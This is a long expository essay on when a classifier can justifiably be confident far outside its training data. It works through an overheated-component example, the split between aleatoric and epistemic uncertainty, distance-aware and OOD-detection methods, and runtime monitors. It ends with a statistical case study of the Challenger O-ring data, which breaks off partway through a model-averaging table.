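# When a classifier may be confident far outside its training data: prior knowledge, trends and new directions

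## The overheated component and the terms needed to discuss it

A classifier is a computer model that takes an input, such as a photograph or a temperature reading, and gives a probability to each possible label, such as "cat" or "failed". It learns from training examples, which are inputs with their correct labels. The patterns it learns may not hold for inputs unlike any of those examples, so engineers commonly want a classifier to become less confident as inputs become less like the training examples. However, some unfamiliar inputs still have fairly obvious labels.

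In an appendix to *JUCAL*, a paper on correcting classifiers' probabilities, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) describe an input far outside the training data. A classifier has to predict from temperature whether an electronic component fails. The training examples cover temperatures from 10 °C to 120 °C, and every component above 100 °C failed. A new component is at 500 °C, 380 degrees above the hottest example. Heiss and colleagues conclude that we can still be "rather certain" that this component fails, because strong prior knowledge leaves "very little epistemic uncertainty".

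It is hard to disagree, but in the main text of the same paper they expect this kind of uncertainty to be higher far from the training data unless the modeller has strong prior knowledge. A lot depends on what counts as strong, and the example does not specify the knowledge. It could be that solder melts, or merely that failures became more common as the temperature rose. The example also has only one input variable, so a new component can differ from the old ones only by being hotter or colder, whereas real inputs can be unfamiliar in many more ways.

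### Inputs, labels and logits

The input is a single number, the component's temperature, and the two labels are "fails" and "survives". The training range is the region of input values that the training examples cover, here 10 °C to 120 °C. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike those the model trained on, but D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that the term has no universal mathematical definition. Their working definition covers inputs that are improbable or impossible under the data distribution. A component at 500 °C is OOD by any reasonable definition.

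A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its most likely label. Many classifiers first compute a logit z, which is the logarithm of the odds of a label, and then convert it into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If p is the probability of failure, the logit is ln(p / (1 − p)). A logit of 0 means even odds, and a logit of about 4.6 corresponds to a probability of 0.99.

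Suppose training produces a model whose logit for failure is 0.2 × (T − 100), where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 90 °C the logit is −2 and the probability of failure is 0.12. At 120 °C the logit is 4 and the probability is 0.98. At 500 °C the logit is 80, which puts the chance of survival at about 2 in 10^35. The only fact about electronics behind this absurd degree of certainty is the slope of a line between 10 °C and 120 °C. The formula would give the same number if T were the price of a house. The prediction of failure at 500 °C is probably right, but an engineer would want a better reason to believe it.

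### Two reasons to be unsure

If 30% of components fail at 95 °C because of small manufacturing differences that a thermometer does not register, an engineer who knows this rate exactly still cannot tell whether the next component will fail. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty about the label that remains even when one knows the true label probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities. An engineer who had tested only four components at 95 °C, for example, could not tell whether the true failure rate was 10% or 60%.

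Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. A dictionary removes the uncertainty about the word but not about the coin. The verdict on the overheated component is a claim that both kinds of uncertainty are small, because nearly all components fail at 500 °C and we know that they do.

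Heiss and colleagues also distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty by what reduces them. More training examples and better prior knowledge reduce epistemic uncertainty but don't affect aleatoric uncertainty. Measuring another property of each component, such as its age, can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, though it typically raises epistemic uncertainty because the model then has more to learn. Prior knowledge is what matters for the overheated component, because the example includes no test results from anywhere near 500 °C.

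Researchers disagree about how to make these definitions exact. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought and show that some of them contradict each other. They consider a model that has narrowed the probability of a label to two candidates, 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the candidates, but close to its minimum if it means the number of candidates left, since there are only two. Another school ties epistemic uncertainty to how densely the training data cover the area around an input. Under that definition, the overheated component at 500 °C has high epistemic uncertainty by definition, regardless of what is known about solder.

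*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes much of the confusion to the use of two words for many distinct quantities. It also lists as misleading an often-repeated claim from a 2017 paper by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal that epistemic uncertainty increases for examples outside the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what one knows. Hüllermeier (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, shows a string of numbers that begins 116, 304, 194, 341 and looks like noise. Each number is the remainder after multiplying the previous one by 237 and dividing by 971, so anyone who knows the rule can predict the next number exactly. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly call the usual numerical split "a modeling convention".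 ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* recommends keeping both words but immediately stating what one means by them. Defining them by the true label probabilities, as above, at least leaves distance out of the definition, so the definition doesn't settle whether a distant input is uncertain.

### How a model can represent its own ignorance

A single probability cannot distinguish chance from ignorance. A forecast of 0.5 might mean that the forecaster is certain the coin is fair or knows nothing about it. To distinguish these cases, a model has to represent several possible values for the probability.

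Bayesian statistics does this with a posterior. One begins with a prior: a set of candidate models, each with a weight that reflects how plausible it seemed before the data came in. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the observed labels, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × probability of the data under that candidate

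The reweighted set is the posterior. The weighted average of the candidates' predictions is the probability of a new label, and the spread of the predictions around that average represents epistemic uncertainty.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for any but the simplest neural networks, so researchers commonly use an ensemble instead. They train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and treat them roughly as draws from the posterior. Heiss and colleagues compare the members to doctors. The uncertainty is aleatoric if every doctor says the case is too unclear to diagnose, and epistemic if each doctor is sure but their diagnoses conflict. The average probability may be the same in both situations, but the patient should react differently.

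### Splitting the uncertainty in bits

The standard way to put numbers on this uses entropy. For two labels, with probability p on one of them, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 bits when the label is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the recipe for an ensemble. Average the members' probabilities and take the entropy of the result; this is the total uncertainty. Then take the entropy of each member separately and average those; this estimates the aleatoric part. The difference is the mutual information, which stands for the epistemic part:

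mutual information = H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of the members' H

It measures how much one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which member is right.

If every member of an ensemble gives the component at 500 °C a 0.99 probability of failure, the average is also 0.99, with an entropy of about 0.08 bits. Each member has the same entropy as the average, so the difference, which is the epistemic part, is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the members instead give 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the average drops to 0.5 and the total uncertainty rises to 1 bit. Each member's entropy is still about 0.08 bits, so the aleatoric part is unchanged and the epistemic part is about 0.92 bits. The table adds three more cases.

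| Members' probability of failure | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 0.6, half 0.4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Ensemble members that split between 0.6 and 0.4 disagree about which label is more likely, yet their mutual information is only 0.03 bits. This is an example of a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg describe: vague members can differ without the mutual information showing much of it. An even spread from 0 to 1, the usual picture of complete ignorance, scores far below an ensemble that has narrowed the question to two sharp answers. Wimmer and colleagues consider this a defect, while Hüllermeier interprets mutual information as a measure of conflict more than ignorance. Heiss and colleagues would treat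 any value above that of the even spread as high, without worrying much about the ranking beyond that point. Their approach is good enough for the overheated component, where the argument is over whether the value should be near zero at all.

A zero deserves more suspicion. It means that the ensemble's members agree, which may be because the evidence supports only one answer or because the same training procedure pushed them all towards the same guess. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that under one type of training, the disagreement within an ensemble shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays above zero.

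### Same data, same distance, different uncertainty

One theory about the component is that heat destroys it, so everything above 100 °C fails. Another is that components fail only between 100 °C and 150 °C, and hotter ones work again. The second theory is implausible, but if both make identical predictions everywhere in the training range, Bayes' rule multiplies their prior probabilities by the same factor, so the data leave the odds between them unchanged.

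Someone with no idea what an electronic component is might give each theory a probability of one half, and would then have 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty about the component at 500 °C. An engineer who gives the second theory a probability of one in a thousand has about 0.01 bits. Both have seen the same examples, so the new input is equally far from the data in both cases.

Testing more components between 10 °C and 120 °C would never help the first person choose, but a single test at 500 °C would settle the question. Young bases a proof on a case with the same structure. All the training inputs are of one type, and their labels are coin flips. A second type of input never appears in training, and a hidden bit fixes its label. However many training examples the learner collects, the mutual information for the second type stays at 1 bit, but one observation of that type brings it to zero. Epistemic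 uncertainty is commonly defined as the part that more training data removes. The standard measure classes all of the uncertainty about the second type as epistemic, so the definition fits this example only if the additional data include that type.

D'Angelo and Henning describe the opposite situation. Their learner considers only two hypotheses, which give different predictions at every possible input. Data from a narrow range are then enough to rule one of them out, which removes the epistemic uncertainty everywhere, even very far from the data. This case differs from Young's in which hypotheses the learner considers at the start and how those hypotheses link predictions in one region of inputs to predictions in another.

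Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the same dependence with two classes of points on a plane. If the learner allows only straight boundaries between the classes, every boundary that fits the data puts a certain new point in the positive class. If it also allows quadratic boundaries, some that fit the same data put the point in the negative class. More restrictive assumptions therefore give less uncertainty. They also note that taking the assumptions to be correct neglects the risk that they are wrong. The calculation doesn't reveal this risk, because the straight boundaries that fit the data all classify the new point the same way, whether or not the true boundary is straight.

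The 380 degrees therefore do not determine how uncertain anyone should be about the component. It is still unclear whether a confident prediction requires a fact about melting solder, or whether a visible trend in the training data can support a prediction that far from the data. It also matters in which directions the knowledge applies. A rule about heat covers a hotter component, but it does not help with one at 60 °C that somebody has dropped in salt water. Heiss and colleagues expect more epistemic uncertainty for an input that leaves the data at right angles to a known trend than for one that lies equally far along the trend.

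## Being far from the data is not the same as being unsure of the label

Many researchers would want a classifier to be unsure about the component at 500 °C. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write that a classifier should not make confident predictions far from its training data, and call this "a minimal requirement for any classifier". Their reason is safety, because when confidence is low, a car can use other sensors or a doctor can check the diagnosis, but a confident mistake doesn't trigger these checks. They also prove that ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, almost always become highly confident far from the data.

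Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, want every classifier to give all labels nearly the same probability far from the data. For the component, that would mean a 50% chance of failure. Green, Rowe and Polleri (2021), in *MACEst*, describe a method that finds the labelled examples most similar to a new input, then lowers the confidence if they are far away or if the classifier got many of them wrong. The method assumes that predictions about an input unlike any training example should not have high confidence.

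### The argument for low confidence

The reasoning behind this view has three premises. A "function" here is any rule that assigns a label to every possible input.

1. There are no training examples near the new input.
2. Without nearby examples, many different functions fit the training data equally well.
3. Those functions disagree about the new input's label.

The conclusion is that the classifier should have low confidence in whatever label it gives.

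Every function that fits the data and is consistent with what we know about heat predicts that a component will fail at 500 °C. Some other functions also fit the data but predict that very hot components work again, which conflicts with that knowledge. Being far from the data therefore doesn't by itself make the label uncertain.

Predictions can differ in many ways and still give the same label. Suppose three engineers estimate that a component will last two seconds, twenty seconds and five minutes at 500 °C. The longest estimate is 150 times the shortest, but all three engineers expect the component to fail. Heiss and colleagues write that epistemic uncertainty usually rises with distance from the data when a model predicts a number, but "for classification, this is more complicated".

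One could repair the argument by counting only the functions that remain plausible given everything we know, but would then have to check whether those functions disagree at each distant input. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) come close to this version in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. They want low confidence for inputs "not explained well by the training data or prior information". They then call inputs far from the training data the most obvious cases, which is true only if the prior information covers roughly the same inputs as the data.

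### Preparing for the worst case

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) give a more rigorous argument in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. They assume that the true label probabilities could be anything outside the region that the training data cover, and prove that giving every label the same probability there minimizes the worst-case loss.

The Brier score is a common penalty for bad forecasts. For two labels, it can be written as the squared difference between the predicted probability that the component fails and the outcome, which is 1 for failure and 0 for survival. A forecast of 0.99 gets a penalty of 0.0001 if the component fails and 0.98 if it survives. A forecast of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 either way, which is the smallest worst-case penalty of any forecast, so 0.5 would be the right choice if an adversary picked the outcome after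 seeing the forecast.

But an engineer who puts the chance of survival at one in a thousand expects a penalty of only about 0.001 from forecasting failure at 0.99. Forecasting 0.5 is better only if the chance of survival is above roughly one in four. The proof applies when nothing is known about the label probabilities except that they add up to one, so it leaves out the knowledge that makes us sure about the component. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their strategy is conservative and that unequal probabilities can be sensible when the world is less hostile.

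Meinke and Hein arrive at a similar rule by a different route. With M labels, their classifier computes

probability of a label = model's probability × chance that the input is familiar + (1/M) × chance that it is unfamiliar

If the model assigns failure a probability of 1 but there is only a 2% chance that the input is familiar, the formula gives a confidence of 0.51. Meinke and Hein chose 1/M for unfamiliar data because such data typically "has no relation to the actual task". This is reasonable for a photograph of a frog sent to a classifier of handwritten digits. But a failure predictor is meant to handle inputs such as a component at 500 °C. Meinke and Hein point out that the formula doesn't change which label ranks first, so the classifier would still predict failure, but with confidence barely above chance.

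Liu and colleagues call a model "distance aware" if some measure of its uncertainty depends only on the distance to the training data and changes in only one direction as that distance grows. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) repeats the definition and calls the property beneficial. Taken literally, the definition requires a model to be equally uncertain about a component at 300 °C and one at −170 °C, because both are 235 degrees from the middle of the training range. An engineer would probably be much surer about the component at 300 °C.

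The distance need not be measured in degrees. Liu and colleagues ask for a measure that reflects meaningful differences, such as the difference in meaning between two sentences. We could choose a measure that puts 500 °C close to 120 °C because both temperatures destroy components, but we would already have to know what happens at 500 °C.

### Two questions about the same input

"Is this input new?" and "What is its label?" are different questions, and any combination of answers is possible.

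| | Label clear | Label unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A component at 110 °C, since all those above 100 °C failed | A component at 95 °C, if 30% of components fail there |
| **New input** | A component at 500 °C | A component at 60 °C that somebody has dropped in salt water |

When a classifier is working well, its confidence distinguishes the columns of this table, but it can't be relied on to distinguish the rows. The components at 110 °C and 500 °C both warrant high confidence, although only one is unusual. A classifier that receives only the temperature also couldn't detect anything unusual about the component from the salt water.

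Runtime monitors are programs that try to block a model's unsafe predictions while it is in use. Most research on them tests whether they can spot unfamiliar inputs, but *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that it should test whether they can spot wrong predictions. A monitor that rejects everything unfamiliar throws away correct predictions and lets through mistakes on familiar inputs. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs generally did worse at finding errors.

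A system may nevertheless need to answer both questions. If a thermometer reads 500 °C, the prediction of failure is a reason to cut the power and order a replacement. The novelty of the reading is a reason to check the thermometer, because a broken sensor could easily produce a number far above any seen before. If the system expresses novelty by lowering the probability of failure to 0.5, the operator loses a useful warning. If it reports only a 99% chance of failure, the operator doesn't learn that the reading is unprecedented. It would be better to report the probability of failure and the novelty of the reading separately.

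Aviation researchers already use separate checks. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing:

- One checks the aircraft's position and angle against the conditions for which engineers designed the system, such as being within three nautical miles of the runway.
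- Another compares properties of the image, including its brightness and saturation, with those of the training images.
- The last looks inside the network for signs that its prediction is wrong.

When Dario and colleagues added fog or noise to the test images, the position data stayed the same, so the position monitor could not detect the change, just as a thermometer cannot detect salt in water. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) also argues for looking inside the network, because an image can seem valid and produce a confident output without activating the features the network normally relies on.

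These monitors all reject suspicious inputs or predictions, which is sensible if a pilot can take over. But a monitor that rejected every unfamiliar temperature would discard the correct prediction at 500 °C.

### Labels that cover every case

The component example also works partly because its labels cover every case. A component either fails or does not fail, however strange its circumstances. Guérin and colleagues give an example where the labels don't cover every case, in which a classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog" is shown a frog. Both labels are wrong, so confidence in either would be unjustified.

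Low confidence doesn't solve this problem either. A classifier that gives the frog a 0.5 probability of being a cat and a 0.5 probability of being a dog has still put all of its probability on wrong labels. Both probabilities should be zero, but they have to add up to one.

When the labels cover every case, a confident answer can be correct, though we may not know which label is correct. The component from the salt water, for example, will either fail or survive. But the labels cover every case only among components. If the thermometer has come loose and is hanging in a flame, neither label applies to what it is measuring.

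Some cases fall in between. Liu and colleagues mention a classifier that has the label "truck" but not "pickup truck" and is given a picture of a pickup truck. Favouring "truck" is sensible here. They contrast this with a cancer model that is given a case of an unfamiliar cancer requiring a completely different treatment, where favouring a familiar label could do harm.

One remedy is to add a label for "anything else", but this depends on guessing in advance what sort of unfamiliar thing will turn up. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried it with a network that had to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using pictures of cups and skyscrapers to teach it the extra label. The label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but the network had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

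### Why low confidence is a poor novelty detector

Li and colleagues mainly criticize the practice of training a classifier on an ordinary task and then using its outputs or internal features to detect OOD inputs. One popular method flags an input when the classifier's confidence is low. They object that this confuses uncertainty about the correct label with uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution.

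Some of Li and colleagues' evidence concerns familiar inputs with unclear labels. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, contains many pictures that show several things from its list of labels. Networks trained on ImageNet are often unsure about these pictures, even though the pictures are entirely typical of the training data. Li and colleagues tested how well uncertainty scores distinguish these pictures from pictures of things not on the list. The result was about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

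The opposite mistake is also common. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models, setting the confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar images would pass. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed.

They found the same with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither was 96% accurate on its own task. At the same kind of threshold, over 95% of examples from another collection, SNLI, passed as familiar. Li and colleagues rightly count these as failures of detection, but SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so many of the confident answers may well have been correct. This case is closer to the component at 500 °C than to the frog that has to be labelled a cat or a dog.

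Li and colleagues question whether epistemic uncertainty is a better signal than confidence for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior narrows to a single set of weights and the epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They trained a simple Bayesian classifier to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and it became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they gave it more training data.

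This argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine all the weights. In Young's example, a second type of input never appears in training, so some weights stay undetermined and the uncertainty remains. Where the uncertainty does shrink, the smaller uncertainty may be bad for detecting novelty but still right for predicting the label. For example, a component at 500 °C is unusual no matter how well we understand what heat does to it.

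Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs can also make it less accurate on inputs that still have a correct label. Li and colleagues trained one image classifier normally and another to give every label equal probability on a large set of unrelated pictures. The second was better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects was more than 10% lower. The researchers recommend developing methods that directly estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, though even a perfect estimate would not determine the input's label.

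### When distance is a useful warning

The best reply is that most classifiers lack anything like our knowledge of heat and solder. An image is a grid of pixel values, and we have no simple law for how the label changes as those values move away from the training data. In such tasks, the functions that fit the training data usually give different predictions far from it, and classifiers make more mistakes there.

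Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories. It classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9% as the images became brighter. Many of these errors are clearly mistakes, since brightening a picture of a ship doesn't turn it into a plane. However, Guérin and colleagues wonder whether one of the brightest dog pictures should still be labeled a dog.

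Green and colleagues found that distance can reveal problems that a classifier's confidence does not. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits, then gave it 10,000 images of random noise. About 30% of its predictions had a confidence above 0.8, even after standard corrections. They compared this with a "trust score", which measures how much closer an input is to examples of the predicted label than to examples of other labels, with 1 meaning no closer. For 95% of the noise images, the score was at most 1.05, compared with around 2 for ordinary digits.

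Since noise has no correct digit, this experiment mainly tests novelty detection. In an experiment more relevant to labels, Green and colleagues gradually added noise to test inputs that did have correct labels, until the classifier was right only about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. The standard methods' average confidence stopped falling at around 50%, but MACEst's confidence matched the falling accuracy much more closely. MACEst did less well on text tasks, which Green and colleagues think was probably because they used a very simple measure of how similar two texts are.

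## How much certainty each kind of prior knowledge gives

An engineer who expects the component to fail at 500 °C could be relying on one of several kinds of knowledge. The weakest is the direction of the effect, that extra heat never makes failure less likely. This is a monotone relation, meaning that raising an input never lowers (or never raises) the probability of a label. A stronger assumption is a functional form, a specific shape for the curve relating temperature to the probability of failure. The engineer may also know the mechanism, the physical process that destroys the component, such as solder melting.

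Knowing the direction of the trend gives a minimum probability of failure, which depends on how many hot components engineers have tested. Knowing the functional form gives an exact probability, but this is often less reliable than it seems. Knowing the mechanism can justify near-certainty, but only if one also knows roughly the temperature at which the process starts.

### Knowing only the direction

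Suppose that engineers tested n components above 100 °C and all of them failed. If each one had a probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of this result was p^n. When p is so low that p^n is under 5%, the result would have been a surprising coincidence. The usual one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore the value of p at which p^n equals 0.05:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Hot components tested, all of which failed | Lower bound on the probability of failure | Highest remaining chance of survival |
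|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 299 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2,995 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

For all but the smallest samples, the highest remaining chance of survival is about 3/n.

These tests only reach 120 °C, but monotonicity extends the bound to higher temperatures. If the probability of failure is at least 0.95 at 120 °C, it is at least 0.95 at every higher temperature, including 500 °C.

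The formula treats the hot components as sharing one probability of failure, although a component at 101 °C is presumably less likely to fail than one at 119 °C. Monotonicity also ensures that the bound still holds for the hottest component. If that component had a probability p of failing, none of the others had a higher one, so the chance that all n failed was at most p^n. The bound also holds if someone chose the 100 °C cut-off after seeing the results, as long as they counted every component from the hottest down to the first survivor. Independence matters more, because if all 59 components came from one faulty batch, the bound may only apply to that batch.

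The best guess can be higher than the lower bound. If someone initially considered every value of p equally plausible and then saw 59 failures in 59 tests, they would give the next component tested under the same conditions a 98% chance of failing. But monotonicity gives no reason to be surer at 500 °C than at 120 °C, because a curve that levels off at the edge of the data is still monotone. It would take 2,995 tests to show that the chance of survival is below one in a thousand. Most people are at least that confident that the component would fail at 500 °C, and they don't ask how many components the engineers tested, so they must be relying on more than the direction of the trend.

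### Assuming a shape

A functional form allows the prediction to become more certain as the temperature rises. With the earlier logit of 0.2 × (T − 100), the sigmoid function gives a survival chance of about 2 in 10^35 at 500 °C. But the sigmoid is a conventional choice, and other curves are just as reasonable.

Statisticians often replace the sigmoid with the probit curve, which comes from the bell-shaped normal distribution. With suitable scaling, the two curves stay within 0.01 of each other at every temperature, so telling them apart would take thousands of tests. At 500 °C, the probit curve gives a survival chance of less than 1 in 10^480.

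One can also use a curve from the Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are much more common. If it has the same slope as the sigmoid at 100 °C, it gives a 0.90 probability of failure at 120 °C, where the sigmoid gives 0.98. A dozen tests at 120 °C might easily not be enough to tell the two curves apart. At 500 °C, the Cauchy curve gives a survival chance of about 1 in 200.

All three curves necessarily predict failure, because they rise with temperature and are already above one half at 120 °C. The label therefore follows from the direction of the trend. The extra certainty comes from the tail of the formula the modeller chose, and the tests between 10 °C and 120 °C provide almost no evidence about that tail.

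### The Challenger launch

The last launch of the space shuttle Challenger, on 28 January 1986, is the best-known real case of this problem. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the cause was the destruction of the seals that were supposed to keep hot gas from leaking through a joint in the right booster rocket.

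The seals were rubber rings called O-rings. The two boosters had six field joints between them, each with a primary O-ring and a backup. Engineers had examined the O-rings from 23 earlier flights, which launched at temperatures from 53 to 81 °F (12 to 27 °C). The forecast for Challenger's launch was 31 °F, just below freezing. Cold is the dangerous direction here, so the monotone assumption is that lower temperatures never make damage less likely.

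In *Challenger*, Cherry reprints an account by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley of the night before the launch. Engineers and managers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a three-hour teleconference about the cold. They looked at a plot of the flights with O-ring damage, which showed damage at both low and high temperatures, and concluded that the flight history gave no evidence of a temperature effect. Some participants still wanted to delay the launch until the temperature rose above 53 °F.

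The plot left out the 16 flights without damage because people thought they held no information about the effect of temperature. But all 16 had launched at 66 °F or above. All four flights below that temperature had damage, compared with three of the 19 others. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 250.

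People therefore disagreed that night about whether cold made O-ring damage more likely, even though the flight records supported the claim that it did. With four damaged flights out of four, the formula above gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/4), or 0.47. Someone who assumed only that cold never makes damage less likely could have put the chance of some O-ring damage at 31 °F at 47% or more.

However, this number depends on which firings one counts. *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, from the National Academies Press, is an appendix by a committee that reviewed the shuttle's safety analysis after the accident. Its data table also lists ground firings of booster motors, including three at 40 °F, 45 °F and 49 °F that showed no O-ring problems. If these count as much as flights, the coldest cases no longer all show damage and the lower bound falls considerably.

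The committee used only the flights. One possible reason for treating the ground firings differently is that the table doesn't list their leak-check pressures, and investigators suspected that high-pressure leak checks contributed to damage on flights. But we can't determine whether a ground firing is comparable to a flight from an assumption about temperature.

### Distress, damage and disaster

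Published probabilities for Challenger range from 13% to 99.96%, largely because they are for different events. The broadest event is "thermal distress", which the Presidential Commission defined as erosion, blow-by or excessive heating of an O-ring. Erosion means hot gas has burned away part of the ring, and blow-by means gas has got past it.

Seven of the 23 flights had thermal distress in at least one field joint. Fitting a logistic curve to these flights gives

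logit of any distress = 15.04 − 0.232 × temperature in °F

The probability of distress is about 0.5 at 65 °F, 0.94 at 53 °F and 0.9996 at 31 °F. The textbook chapter *Examples and applications* fits the same curve in degrees Celsius and also gets 0.9996. The chapter rightly warns about extrapolation. The figure of 0.9996 uses only the best estimate of the slope, but the chapter's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.92 per degree Celsius, so the steepest plausible slope is more than eight times the shallowest.

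Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, counts individual rings instead of flights. The 23 flights had six primary rings each, 138 in total, and nine were damaged. A logistic curve fitted to all 138 gives each ring a 0.82 probability of damage at 31 °F.

One flight at 75 °F had two damaged rings, although the curve gave each ring on that flight less than a 3% chance of damage. Both rings had blow-by without erosion, whereas the damaged rings on every other flight had erosion. Simonoff therefore also fitted the curve without this flight, and then without two flights at 70 °F that had one damaged ring each.

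| Flights included | Probability of damage per ring at 53 °F | Probability of damage per ring at 31 °F |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| All except the 75 °F flight | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| All except that flight and two at 70 °F | 0.39 | 0.997 |

On the coldest earlier flight, at 53 °F, two of the six rings had damage, which is compatible with all three curves. At 31 °F, a ring's predicted chance of escaping damage ranges from about 1 in 5 to about 1 in 300, depending on which warm flights are included. A logistic curve has only one slope, so a couple of damaged rings in warm weather can change the prediction at 31 °F.

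The estimate even depends on which textbook the data come from. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* compares the data sets from two statistics books. One gives a failure probability of 0.82 per ring at 31 °F, in agreement with Simonoff, and the other gives 0.99. The first seems to match the original records, and the two data sets are probably counts of slightly different things.

A damaged ring doesn't necessarily destroy a shuttle, since all seven of the earlier flights with damage came back. To estimate the risk of disaster, the committee in the National Academies Press appendix broke it into steps. For each joint, it estimated the following probabilities at 31 °F:

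| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hot gas erodes the primary ring | 0.95 | Logistic curve extended to 31 °F |
| Gas blows past the eroded ring | 0.29 | 7 of 24 eroded rings |
| Gas erodes the secondary ring too | 0.29 | 2 of 7 cases |
| The eroded secondary ring fails | Unknown | No such failure before Challenger |

The probabilities of the first three steps multiply to about 0.08. No flight data existed for the last step, so the committee left its probability as a variable. If it is 0.25, the chance that at least one of the six joints fails is 11%. In July 1985 a Thiokol engineer had called the outcome of a similar situation in a field joint a "jump ball". If that means a probability of 0.5, the chance of at least one failure is 22%. If an eroded secondary ring always fails, the chance is 39%.

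In a 1989 risk analysis, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31 °F, and would have been at least 2% if the launch had been postponed until it was 60 °F. A 13% risk is far too high for a crewed launch, but it is far from certainty. A classifier trained to predict O-ring distress would have given distress a probability of 0.9996 that morning. Postponing the launch was the right decision, but anyone who took 0.9996 as the probability of losing the shuttle would have been badly wrong.

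### Curves that fit equally well

Dalal and his co-authors used a logistic curve to estimate the probability that a single primary ring would erode at 31 °F, and gave a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, calculates that observing about three joints at that temperature would give an interval this narrow, but nobody had observed any. He concludes that Dalal and his co-authors probably understated the uncertainty of extrapolating.

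The statistician Michael Lavine had made a similar objection in 1991, showing that other standard curves give different predictions at 31 °F. Draper built on this by giving six models equal prior probabilities and applying Bayes' rule. Three differ only in the curve that converts a straight line into a probability: the logistic curve, the probit curve and the complementary log-log curve, which approaches 1 more abruptly than it approaches 0. A fourth model adds the pressure used in the leak checks. A fifth, the quadratic model, adds the square of the temperature, which allows the trend to bend or reverse. The last assumes that temperature has no effect, as some people involved in the launch decision believed.

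| Model | Average probability of erosion at 31 °F | Posterior probability of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Logistic | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Probit | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Logistic with leak-check pressure | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Logistic with temperature squared | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| No temperature effect | 0.05 | 0.005 |

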